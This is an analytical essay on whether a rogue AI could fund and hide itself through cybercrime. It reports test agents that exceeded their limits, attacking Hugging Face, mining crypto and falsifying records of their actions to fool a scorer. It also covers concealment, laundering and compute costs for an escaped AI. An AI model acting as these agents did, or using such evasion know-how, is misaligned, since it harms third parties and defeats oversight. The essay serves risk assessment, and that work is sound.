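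Neither Alibaba nor the research team had answered Axios' questions when it published *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* in March 2026, so the evidence comes mainly from the developers, though they had little reason to invent an embarrassing failure. They responded by restricting ROME more tightly and changing its training. ROME had put chips that its developers could switch off to a different use, but it had gained no new hardware.

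### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. The company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some that were stuck on apparently impossible tasks found a way to exchange messages.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. The agents that took part divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. They also sometimes got in each other's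 way.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, in the attack on Hugging Face, AI agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers, took full control of at least one, and obtained login details and a limited amount of private data. Before that, an agent had taken over part of a customer's application at Modal, a cloud computing company, which gave the agents a base for later attacks. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also gained full control of a group of computers that OpenAI used for research.

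None of this raised the agents' test scores. Most agents already had the correct answers but believed the scoring system would check how they got them, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't do. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and OpenAI puts more weight on their search for solutions to copy, but neither suggests the agents were after money.

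Although the agents had control of another company's servers, they still depended on OpenAI's computers to keep running. By the morning of 12 July, many of their runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. The attack then slowed, partly for this reason and partly because it had produced nothing useful.

OpenAI took much longer to understand the problem than the dates of the attack suggest. An agent left the first unauthorised message during training on 12 May, and two weeks later agents began accessing the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related security incident in early July did not realise how serious it was. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, six days after agents had found login details for some of its users' accounts. OpenAI's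 own security alert came on 19 July, almost ten weeks after the first message, and the company linked its agents to the attack the next day.

Some agents also tampered with the records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the records they evaluated. In the cases they saw, the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer rather than people. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and mostly studied the period from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

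### Unsanctioned actions in a British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, had a smaller incident two weeks later. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of hacking exercises on simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

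Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Such small numbers are a poor guide to how often this would happen elsewhere, especially because the runs were not independent, as one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code. According to the software developer Willison (2026), the agent briefly gained access to another person's system after that person ran the code in isolation to examine it. The attempt lasted about 34 hours, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

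AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July, about three days after the unsanctioned activity began, and stopped the tests within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no system designed for monitoring these tests in real time.

The test conditions probably contributed to the behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs with correct instructions. AISI could not tell when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

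### Has an AI lived on what it took?

In none of these incidents is an AI known to have paid for its own computing power with stolen money, or to have kept running on stolen machines after its operators stopped it. As of early August 2026, AISI had seen no clear sign that behaviour like that in its tests was happening elsewhere. AI agents have copied themselves onto other computers in laboratory demonstrations, but those computers were weakly secured.

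The agents at OpenAI and AISI had little reason to support themselves, because their operators supplied the hardware and their tests did not reward making money. Their behaviour is therefore better evidence of how much access agents can get than of how much money they could earn if they tried. The behaviour was discovered partly because the operators had detailed records, which they might not have for an AI running on somebody else's computers.

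An agent would also need its model's weights to keep running on a captured server. After the July incident, OpenAI isolated the weights of the model mainly responsible and began tightening access to its other models' weights.

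## How would an AI differ from a criminal gang?

An AI that escaped with a copy of its own weights would deal with the same banks, launderers and police as a ransomware group. But several of its differences from the people in that group would help it.

### No prison and no payroll

Police can't imprison software, so an AI wouldn't need a safe haven to avoid arrest. The threat of prison, which deters many people from crime, might also have no effect on an AI.

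However, an AI would lose the skills it needs to rebuild if police found every machine that held its weights. Criminals who stay free keep their skills, as Emotet's operators did after police seized their servers. One hidden copy of the weights would preserve the AI's skills, and storing a copy is cheap, but the copy couldn't act until someone or something started it on powerful hardware.

An AI also pays no wages, but eliminating all of Conti's running costs would have raised its profit by less than 4%. Most of Conti's profit probably went to the people in charge. An AI has no personal expenses such as houses or cars, so it could reinvest that money.

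Suppose two operations each start with $1 million and earn 100% a year on whatever they invest. One reinvests everything and has $32 million after five years. The other spends half its earnings and has $7.6 million. The difference is this large only if both can keep finding investments that pay 100%. In ransomware, where more attacks have brought in few extra payments, a group that spent all its profits on more attacks would soon earn much less on each dollar. An AI could instead buy computing power to run more copies of itself, but those copies would need paying work too.

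### Would the copies trust each other?

A BlackCat affiliate apparently lost his share of a ransom because he had to trust the people who collected it. Copies of one AI might all have the same goal, in which case none would have a reason to keep the money for itself. They could also attack many targets at once without recruiters or managers. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved a little like this, though they didn't always work together smoothly.

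Experiments with simple games make such trust look less dependable. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had pairs of language models play 20 rounds of a game in which each player gets 10 points per round and can put any number of them into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and splits it equally. If a player contributes C points and the two players together contribute T, that player's gain for the round is:

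(10 − C) + 1.6T/2

Each contributed point returns 0.8 points to the player who gave it, so a selfish player keeps everything. Two selfish players get 10 points each, while two who contribute everything get 16 each.

The researchers told some models that they were playing another AI and told others, falsely, that they were playing themselves. When both players were told to put collective welfare first, GPT-4o contributed an average of 2.3 points less if it was told it faced itself. Claude Sonnet 4, when told to maximise its own payoff, contributed 3 to 4 points more. When the researchers reworded the instructions, stopped repeating the rules every round and stopped asking for reasons, all the differences shrank to 1.3 points or less. Telling a model that it faces a copy therefore doesn't reliably make it more cooperative.

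*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) covers 25 models. In its prisoner's dilemma game, two players get three points each if both cooperate and one each if both defect, but a player who cooperates with a defector gets nothing. Anthropic's models cooperated 69–72% of the time and Google's 8–57%. Some models cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth and last, when the other player could no longer retaliate. How well copies of an AI cooperate with each other might therefore depend heavily on which model they are.

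In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), models cooperated more with partners who had a good reputation or played generously. Investigators could exploit this by posing as reliable partners, as they do with human criminals. Copies of a model share other weaknesses, so a message that tricks one may trick them all, whereas in a gang somebody might notice the mistake.

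### Better hackers on both sides

An AI might become a better hacker than any person. Experts cited in CTV News' *AI isn't the biggest cybersecurity problem. People are* say that AI agents have so far extended existing methods, such as phishing and malware, without creating wholly new ones. But an AI wouldn't need new methods to outdo today's criminals if it could use the old ones faster and against more targets. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni calls AI "just the tool" and thinks people are the ones to watch. This describes most AI-assisted crime well, but it doesn't fit the attack on Hugging Face, which nobody ordered.

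Defenders can use similar models to look for flaws in their own software and watch their networks for intruders, usually with far more hardware and no need to hide. But a fix protects users only once they install it, which many of WannaCry's victims hadn't done. If AI speeds up finding flaws more than fixing them, attackers will gain, at least for a while. Organisations with few technical staff would probably suffer most.

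### The cost of staying alive

An AI needs expensive chips to run and has to keep paying for them or stealing them, while a person in hiding needs little more than food and a room. The Betcoin thief could wait 11 months before moving the stolen coins. An AI that couldn't pay for its servers for that long would stop running, so it might have to sell stolen coins sooner and on worse terms.

The AI could instead shut itself down and arrange for a small program or a paid helper to restart it later. Waiting would then cost almost nothing, but it couldn't react if police found its stored copy or an exchange changed its rules in the meantime.

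An AI also has no passport and can't open a bank account in its own name. Axios points out that agents can instead use cryptocurrency to exchange funds and set up businesses. North Korea's remote workers can't use their real names and get jobs with false ones, so the lack of a legal identity is probably a hindrance rather than an absolute barrier. It matters more for keeping wealth, because any house or company that an AI bought would legally belong to somebody else, who could decide to keep it.

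No country has a duty to protect an AI. Russia's ban on extraditing its citizens wouldn't cover software. A militia or corrupt official might host an AI's machines for money, as some host scam compounds. But a host with access to the machines might copy the AI and try to run the copy under the host's control, which could be worth more than the rent.

### Helpers and informants

An AI would need people to receive parcels, appear in person for identity checks and repair machines. Christina Chapman's laptop farm showed that such help can be cheap. Helpers who don't know who they are working for also have less to tell the police.

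Friendship, family ties or shared guilt can hold a gang together. A stranger hired online by an AI would have less reason to be loyal, and might sell the hardware or keep the money. If the AI had hidden what it was, someone willing to help with an ordinary fraud might also go to the police on learning that the client was an escaped AI.

### The developer's copy

If an AI escaped from the company that made it, the company would probably still have the same weights and records of how the model behaved, whereas police have never had an exact copy of a gang's leader to question. The company's staff could test their copy of the model in simulated situations to see how it looked for servers, what false names it chose or which messages made it stop, and then look for the same habits elsewhere. Detailed records have already helped investigators reconstruct much of the attack on Hugging Face.

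This advantage would shrink as the escaped AI changed. It would gather notes and experience that the company's copy lacked, and it could retrain itself if it had enough hardware. It would also know that the company had a copy and might deliberately act out of character. If the weights had been public from the start, investigators would have them too but might not know which of many modified versions they were looking for.

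### A stronger response

Governments might do far more to stop a rogue AI than they do to stop a gang. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes three classes of response to a hostile AI, and only the mildest resembles an ordinary takedown. The mildest class involves closer monitoring, isolating particular systems and using other AIs against the hostile one. In the second, countries would work together on measures such as shutting down networks and cutting off computing power. In the third, governments would shut down power supplies and factories and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. They would have to remove the AI before restoring these systems, because dormant copies could otherwise start again.

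No gang has faced anything like the two stronger responses. But Gruetzemacher expects both to do extreme harm to society, so a government might hesitate until it was too late. He also thinks credible plans could deter an AI that was weighing its chances. Deterrence would work only if the AI believed the plans and preferred to avoid the risk.

Governments would first have to know whether they were fighting an AI or a criminal gang. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who was responsible. Governments would probably treat an AI that looked like a ransomware group as one, so the AI would have a reason to imitate criminals and stay fairly small, which would slow its growth.

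### Do the limits come from ability or from the world?

How much better an AI could do than a gang depends on what has stopped gangs from earning more. If they lacked skill, a more skilled AI should earn far more, but extra skill would help less if victims, banks and governments held them back. Groups with excellent hackers or a sympathetic government provide a partial test, because a limit they escaped is unlikely to be fixed.

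| Limit | Group that faced it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Strong security | North Korea's hackers, at Bybit | They got in through a supplier |
| Arrest | North Korea's hackers | Their government employs them |
| Laundering a very large sum | North Korea's hackers, after Bybit | They moved most of it, with months of delay |
| Sanctions on payments | Evil Corp | It partly avoided them by changing names |
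| Attacks on a group's own servers | REvil | Foreign agencies forced it offline despite Russia's tolerance |
| Victims' refusal to pay | CL0P | Fewer victims paid as it repeated its method |
| Few targets with huge sums | North Korea's hackers | One theft made up about 70% of their 2025 total |

Skill and state support helped most with breaking in, avoiding arrest and laundering money. They helped much less when victims had to agree to pay or when few targets held enough money.

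Two comparisons show that both explanations are partly right. CL0P used much the same method in 2021 and 2023, but the share of victims who paid fell by about nine tenths. Most of that drop probably came from differences in the victims and the data it stole, because the group's skill had not fallen nearly as much. The North Korean developer who robbed Munchables cashed out almost nothing, but less than a year later the Bybit thieves laundered most of a far larger sum. Both probably had access to similar launderers, so the Bybit thieves' much better preparation probably explains most of the difference.

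All these groups were human, so their record can't show which limits would stop something far more capable. An AI that understood people better might find an argument that persuaded a reluctant victim to pay, so a victim's refusal may not be an external limit. Other obstacles would remain however persuasive the AI was, such as the impossibility of proving that it had deleted every copy of a stolen file.

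### Floor or ceiling?

Proponents of the takeover argument treat what criminals have achieved as a minimum, because an AI with at least the same skills could repeat it and then do more. Some expect it to do much more. The Rogue Replication Timeline, one writer's variation on the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, depicts self-replicating AIs spreading from mid-2026. None of the publicly known incidents from that summer involved an AI that supported itself.

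Past cybercrime sets a lower bound on what is possible, but it is a poor guide to what an ordinary attempt would earn. One campaign that mined cryptocurrency on hijacked computers made about 2,000 times as much as the average campaign outside the top ten. An equally skilled newcomer couldn't count on the same luck. An AI could compensate by trying many times. If each attempt has a 1% chance of great success, ten attempts have about a 10% chance of producing at least one, and 100 attempts have about a 63% chance. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, but each failure may warn the next victim.

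Sceptics think criminals' past earnings are closer to an upper limit than a lower one on what an AI could earn, because criminals' income depends on other people. In ransomware, income is roughly the number of victims multiplied by the share who pay and the average payment. An AI could easily increase the number of victims, but the share who pay has been falling. Even an AI that took over the whole trade would earn only about $1 billion a year unless it changed how victims behaved.

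Any limit on how much fraud can bring in is much higher than the limit for ransomware. Even the UN's lowest estimate of scam losses in the Asia-Pacific region in 2025 was roughly 100 times the worldwide ransomware total. An AI that replaced scam workers might steal more than today's gangs do before victims and banks adapted.

The history of cybercrime also puts no upper limit on what an AI could earn from ordinary work under a false name. The AI's competitors would include legal copies of similar models, which companies can use without paying the extra cost of hiding.

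The ceiling argument is therefore much stronger for extortion than for fraud or wages, and it applies mainly to steady income, not to a single large theft.

### Thieves who had enough

Many criminals stop once they have a comfortable income, so the amounts they made may understate what was possible. Users of criminal forums advised keeping mining botnets small, for instance, and BlackCat's administrators disappeared after one large ransom. Someone who already has $10 million gains less from another $10 million than from the first, but risks just as many years in prison.

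An AI that always wanted more money could gather more than most criminals do, but it would also fail more often. Suppose a thief with $10 million can try once a year to double it, with a 20% chance of losing everything. Another attempt would leave the thief with $16 million on average, yet many people would sensibly keep the $10 million. An agent that cared only about the average would keep trying. After five years, it would have a 33% chance of holding $320 million and a 67% chance of holding nothing, for an average of about $105 million. An AI could reduce the damage by keeping one copy of itself, and some of the money, out of each attempt.

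North Korea always has a use for more foreign currency, so it gives a rough idea of what happens when a group never becomes rich enough to stop. Its hackers stole about 11 times as much in 2025 as Conti received in 2021, though state training and protection explain part of the difference. Some private criminals also keep going long after they are rich, as Chen Zhi of the Prince Group allegedly did.

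### An AI that already has a job

An AI deployed inside a company wouldn't start from nothing. The company would pay for its chips, give it accounts and passwords, and perhaps let it spend money. The AI could use these resources without a false identity or money laundering. ROME, for example, mined cryptocurrency on chips it already had. A dishonest employee is therefore a closer comparison than a botnet operator. But the company could watch the AI much more closely than police can watch a gang.

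An AI might also gain power through access, without much wealth. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI regards loss of control as a matter of degree and doubts that it will be as catastrophic as people predict. *Rogue AI Agents wreak havoc as concern grows at OpenAI* (2026), a post on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, quotes him asking, "What coercive power will rogue AIs actually have?" It replies that agents could get this power by taking over essential software, such as the systems that transfer money or run the electric grid.

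An AI that controlled such systems could do great damage, but that alone wouldn't make people pay or obey. To make people obey, it would have to convince them that it would stop the damage if they complied, and keep control of the systems while they tried to remove it.

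## What could an AI buy with such sums, and would anyone notice?

At late-2026 prices, an AI could rent the hardware to run one capable model for about $200,000 a year, while training a model the size of Grok 4 would cost more than $1 billion. Many criminals have made $200,000, but only the largest thefts and fraud networks have brought in more than $1 billion. A cloud company would have little reason to notice one more small customer, but very few sellers could supply the chips for the training run.

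### The price of computing power

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which combines prices from large cloud companies, smaller providers and marketplaces, put the rental price of an H100 chip at $2.82 an hour in November 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for completed rentals in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised prices. At $2.82, renting one chip for a year costs about $24,700 and renting an eight-chip machine costs about $198,000, or $247,000 at the median advertised price.

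The rent also depends heavily on the seller and the contract. SemiAnalysis lists the faster B200 at $3.68 an hour, or about $32,000 a year, well below the $55,000 implied by the price Cruz gave for a server.

The proxy service 911 S5 allegedly brought in about $21.6 million a year, enough to rent 870 H100s. The $820 million that Chainalysis first traced to ransomware groups for 2025 would rent about 33,000. Both figures assume that chips are available. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, demand for AI services rose so quickly in spring 2026 that H100 rental prices went up by 40%, and on-demand chips were sold out from February to April. An AI without a contract might have had to wait during those months.

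### Three levels of need

The lowest level of spending would pay to run one capable open-weight model, which anyone can download. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, takes up about 336 gigabytes after heavy compression. It fits on an eight-chip H100 machine, which has 640 gigabytes of memory, and running it there costs about $200,000 a year. An AI that had escaped with its own weights would face a similar bill.

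A smaller model, with 70 billion weights, fits on a single chip that Akamai's *Cloud GPU Pricing* lists at $3 an hour, or about $26,000 a year. A model with ten trillion weights would need about ten of the eight-chip machines and cost roughly $2 million a year.

The middle level is running thousands of copies. Copies can share a machine because they use the same weights, and how many can share one depends on the model and the length of its tasks. If we assume an eight-chip machine handles 20 copies, 5,000 copies need 2,000 chips and cost about $50 million a year. At 100 copies per machine, the cost falls to about $10 million.

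Newer chips could reduce it further. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian-language article on Epoch AI's estimates, says that one Nvidia GB300 chip should be able to serve eight times as many AI agents as an H200, a chip from the H100's generation. But in a test with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 ran at only about half the speed Epoch AI had calculated.

At $50 million for 5,000 copies, each copy costs about $10,000 a year, far less than the $60,000 or more that a scam compound worker brings in. An AI whose copies earned that much wouldn't need $50 million up front. It could start with a few machines and use its earnings to add more for as long as it found more victims or employers.

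The highest level is training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert a training run into dollars with this formula:

cost = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. An H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so at 30% utilisation (the share of peak speed that the training run achieves), the run would need 468 million chip-hours. At $2.82 per chip-hour, it would cost $1.3 billion. Finishing within three months would require about 214,000 chips at the same time. Utilisation of 15%, the bottom of the range that Denain and Wu assume for most training, would double the cost.

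The final run is also a small part of what a developer spends on computing. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of it on the final training of released models. Most of the rest paid for experiments and for models the company never released. An AI that copied known methods might skip many of these experiments, but the evidence that imitators save much is weak. Final training accounted for 23% of research and development computing spending at the Chinese company MiniMax and 12% at its rival Z.ai, compared with 10% at OpenAI.

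These two companies also show that useful training costs far less than frontier training. MiniMax spent $141 million on computing for research and development in a year, and Z.ai spent $216 million. Conti's income in 2021 would have covered MiniMax's bill, so a criminal group has already earned enough to pay for a serious AI developer's computing, though not a leading developer's.

### Which criminals could have paid?

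The next table applies late-2026 rents to every case, so it shows what each sum would buy now rather than at the time. The last column subtracts known losses, or an assumed 15% to 25% where the losses are unknown, because a well-organised thief can probably keep the rest.

| Case | Gross income | H100s for a year | Highest level, gross | Highest level after losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | $10,284 | Less than 1 | None | None |
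| WannaCry | $99,549 | 4 | None | None |
| Storm, per year | $3.5 million | 140 | One model | One model |
| 911 S5, per year (alleged) | $21.6 million | 870 | One model | One model |
| Munchables theft | $62.5 million | 2,500 | Thousands of copies | None |
| Bitfinex theft, at 2016 prices | $71 million | 2,900 | Thousands of copies | One model |
| Dark Angels, one ransom | $75 million | 3,000 | Thousands of copies | Thousands of copies |
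| Conti, 2021 | $180 million | 7,300 | Thousands of copies | Thousands of copies |
| All ransomware groups, 2025 | $820 million | 33,000 | Thousands of copies | Thousands of copies |
| Bybit theft | $1.46 billion | 59,000 | Frontier training | Slightly too little |
| Prince Group chairman's bitcoin (alleged) | $15 billion | 600,000 | Frontier training | None, if the United States keeps the coins |

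The Munchables thief at first held enough to rent 2,500 chips for a year, but ended up with enough to rent a single eight-chip machine for 11 days. The Bybit thieves probably kept $1.1 billion to $1.2 billion, so laundering costs alone could have left them just short of the money for a $1.3 billion training run. The cost estimate is too rough for that gap to mean much, and North Korea's total thefts in 2025 would have paid for the run even after losses.

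Seizures matter less to an operator who spends quickly. Wang still had about $60 million in assets when police arrested him, enough to run 5,000 copies of a model for over a year. Police could seize his property, but they couldn't have recovered money already spent on renting chips. An AI that spent all its income on computing would leave less to confiscate, but it would have no reserves if a provider closed its account.

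Even the largest of these sums is small beside the industry's spending. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the biggest cloud companies' expected spending on building AI capacity that year at nearly $700 billion, and Tom's Hardware later put the plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at about $725 billion. At that rate, the four companies would spend in about ten hours as much as all ransomware victims paid in 2025. The estimated annual profit of South-East Asia's scam centres, nearly $40 billion, is more than 5% of the four companies' planned spending, but it is shared among hundreds of separate centres.

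AI developers' spending has very quickly outgrown sums of this size. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023, about a third of what ransomware groups received that year. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it spent nearly $10 billion.

The cost of a frontier model's final training run has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). But matching an older model has become cheaper. By the paper's estimate, developers could reproduce a 2023 model in 2026 for less than $10 million, even if the original training had cost several times as much. A steady criminal income therefore buys a more capable model each year, but covers a smaller share of the cost of the newest one.

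### What "quietly" can mean

An operation can be unseen, meaning nobody knows it is happening. It can be anonymous, meaning people see the activity but don't know who is behind it. Or it can be out of reach, meaning people know who is responsible but nobody can stop them.

The intruder who used METR's key went unseen for three weeks, and an American company employed a team of North Korean developers for eight years. Whoever wrote the Conficker worm stayed anonymous even though researchers studied it closely. Evgeniy Bogachev is out of reach in Russia, despite an American reward for his arrest.

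Anonymity protects a gang better than it would protect an AI. Police who seize an anonymous gang's servers still don't know whom to arrest, so its members can start again. If a cloud company shut down the machines an AI was running on, the AI would stop running on them, even if the company thought it had only closed a fraudster's account. An AI would be out of reach only if its hardware were somewhere nobody was willing to switch it off. An AI that starts with only an internet connection would therefore rely mostly on going unnoticed.

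People may notice the income without noticing what it pays for. The cryptocurrency industry knew about the Bybit theft within hours, but if the thieves had paid for a cloud account with laundered money months later, that knowledge wouldn't necessarily have exposed the account. Karnofsky's AI would have to hide the use of its servers, while an AI that stole as much as the Bybit thieves would also have to keep anyone from tracing the payment back to the theft.

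### How long did operations stay hidden?

Each count in the next table starts from the first known activity. "Noticed" means that somebody recognised that something was wrong, even if they did not understand it or know who was responsible.

| Operation | Peak scale | Time until noticed | Time until stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bybit theft | $1.46 billion | 18 minutes | Not stopped, about 4.5% frozen |
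| WannaCry | 230,000 computers | Hours | About 7 hours, for locking new computers |
| NotPetya | 670,000 computers | Hours | Less than a day, for payments |
| Stolen Gemini key | $82,000 of use | About 2 days | About 2 days |
| Agents in the British test | 10 test runs | About 3 days | Within an hour of the alert |
| OpenAI's test agents | 1,200 agents | About 2 weeks | About 10 weeks |
| Stolen METR key | $600,000 of use | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
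| Mirai | 600,000 devices | Less than 2 months | Shrank within 7 months, but variants continued |
| Kimwolf | 1–2 million devices | Less than 3 months | About 7 months |
| Chapman's laptop farm | 311 companies | Unknown | 3 years |
| LockBit | Over $100 million for its administrator | From the first ransom demand | 4 years 5 months, then weakened |
| 911 S5 | Millions of computers | Unknown | 8 years |

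How soon an operation was noticed depended more on what it did to its victims than on how many it had. WannaCry infected fewer computers than Kimwolf but attracted attention within hours because it locked people's files, whereas Kimwolf's devices kept working. 911 S5 was among the largest botnets on record, yet it lasted longer than any other operation in the table.

How quickly a theft of AI access is discovered seems to depend more on its size relative to normal use than on its absolute size. The Mexican developers lost $82,000, about 450 times their usual monthly bill, and the theft was discovered in about two days. The METR theft was seven times as large but lasted three weeks, because heavy use was normal there.

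Every operation in the sample was eventually discovered, so the sample can't show how size affects the chance of never being discovered. If small operations usually escape notice, the small ones in the table are unusually conspicuous, which could hide a real tendency for growth to attract attention. The start dates are also uncertain, because investigators usually work them out afterwards and may miss the earliest activity.

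We can still compare these times with how long an AI would need to grow. Growing from $200,000 a year to $1.3 billion takes between 12 and 13 doublings. An AI that doubled its income every three months would need just over three years, and one that doubled it every year would need almost 13. LockBit and 911 S5 lasted more than three years, but people knew about LockBit throughout. A huge theft would be much faster, but it would prompt an investigation almost at once.

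### Would a seller notice the customer?

Cloud companies have reason to check who rents their chips, since a customer who doesn't pay can run up a large bill. In October 2026, Akamai asked new customers who wanted GPUs (the chips used for AI) to contact its staff, who reviewed the account before setting it up. It required a valid credit card and, for some chips, a contract. Customers could sign up directly for its cheaper plans, which started at $0.52 an hour, but had to request access to its most powerful chips, even to rent just one.

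These checks help establish whether a customer can pay. Staff who review an account may also ask what the customer plans to do, but an AI running a small business under a false name could look much like any other start-up. One eight-chip machine costs about $16,500 a month, and spending that much is unlikely to stand out.

Renting 2,000 chips to run thousands of copies would bring more scrutiny. Compute Desk (2026), a company that publishes rental price indexes, says that most computing power is sold in private deals for large amounts of reserved capacity, so the seller's staff would normally deal with the buyer directly. SemiAnalysis assumes in its prices for contracts of three months or more that the customer pays 25% in advance. For a year's rent of 2,000 chips, that would be about $12 million. The seller and its bank would want to know where that money came from.

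But the order itself wouldn't stand out. MiniMax spent almost three times as much in a year and rented all of its research computing from cloud companies. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. Among that many agents, 5,000 rogue copies would be hard to pick out by their computing use alone.

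Frontier training would be much harder to conceal. The 214,000 chips needed for a three-month run equal about an eighth of OpenAI's total capacity, which Epoch AI estimates at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Only a few companies could supply that many at once, and they would normally know their largest customers well. Sellers would therefore probably check each purchase of more than a few powerful chips, but people outside the seller would probably notice only a purchase of tens of thousands or more.

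Chip smuggling is the best evidence that large quantities of chips can still escape control. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, which gives sellers and customs officials a reason to examine big orders. Even so, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled there by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, which would be about a third of China's total computing power.

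Outsiders could see part of this trade without knowing every buyer. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that trade data suggest smugglers sent $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. That is about three times what a three-month frontier run would need, but the buyers were in a country that wanted the chips and had data centres for them. An AI that owned chips instead of renting them would also need a building, a large power supply and people to maintain the machines.
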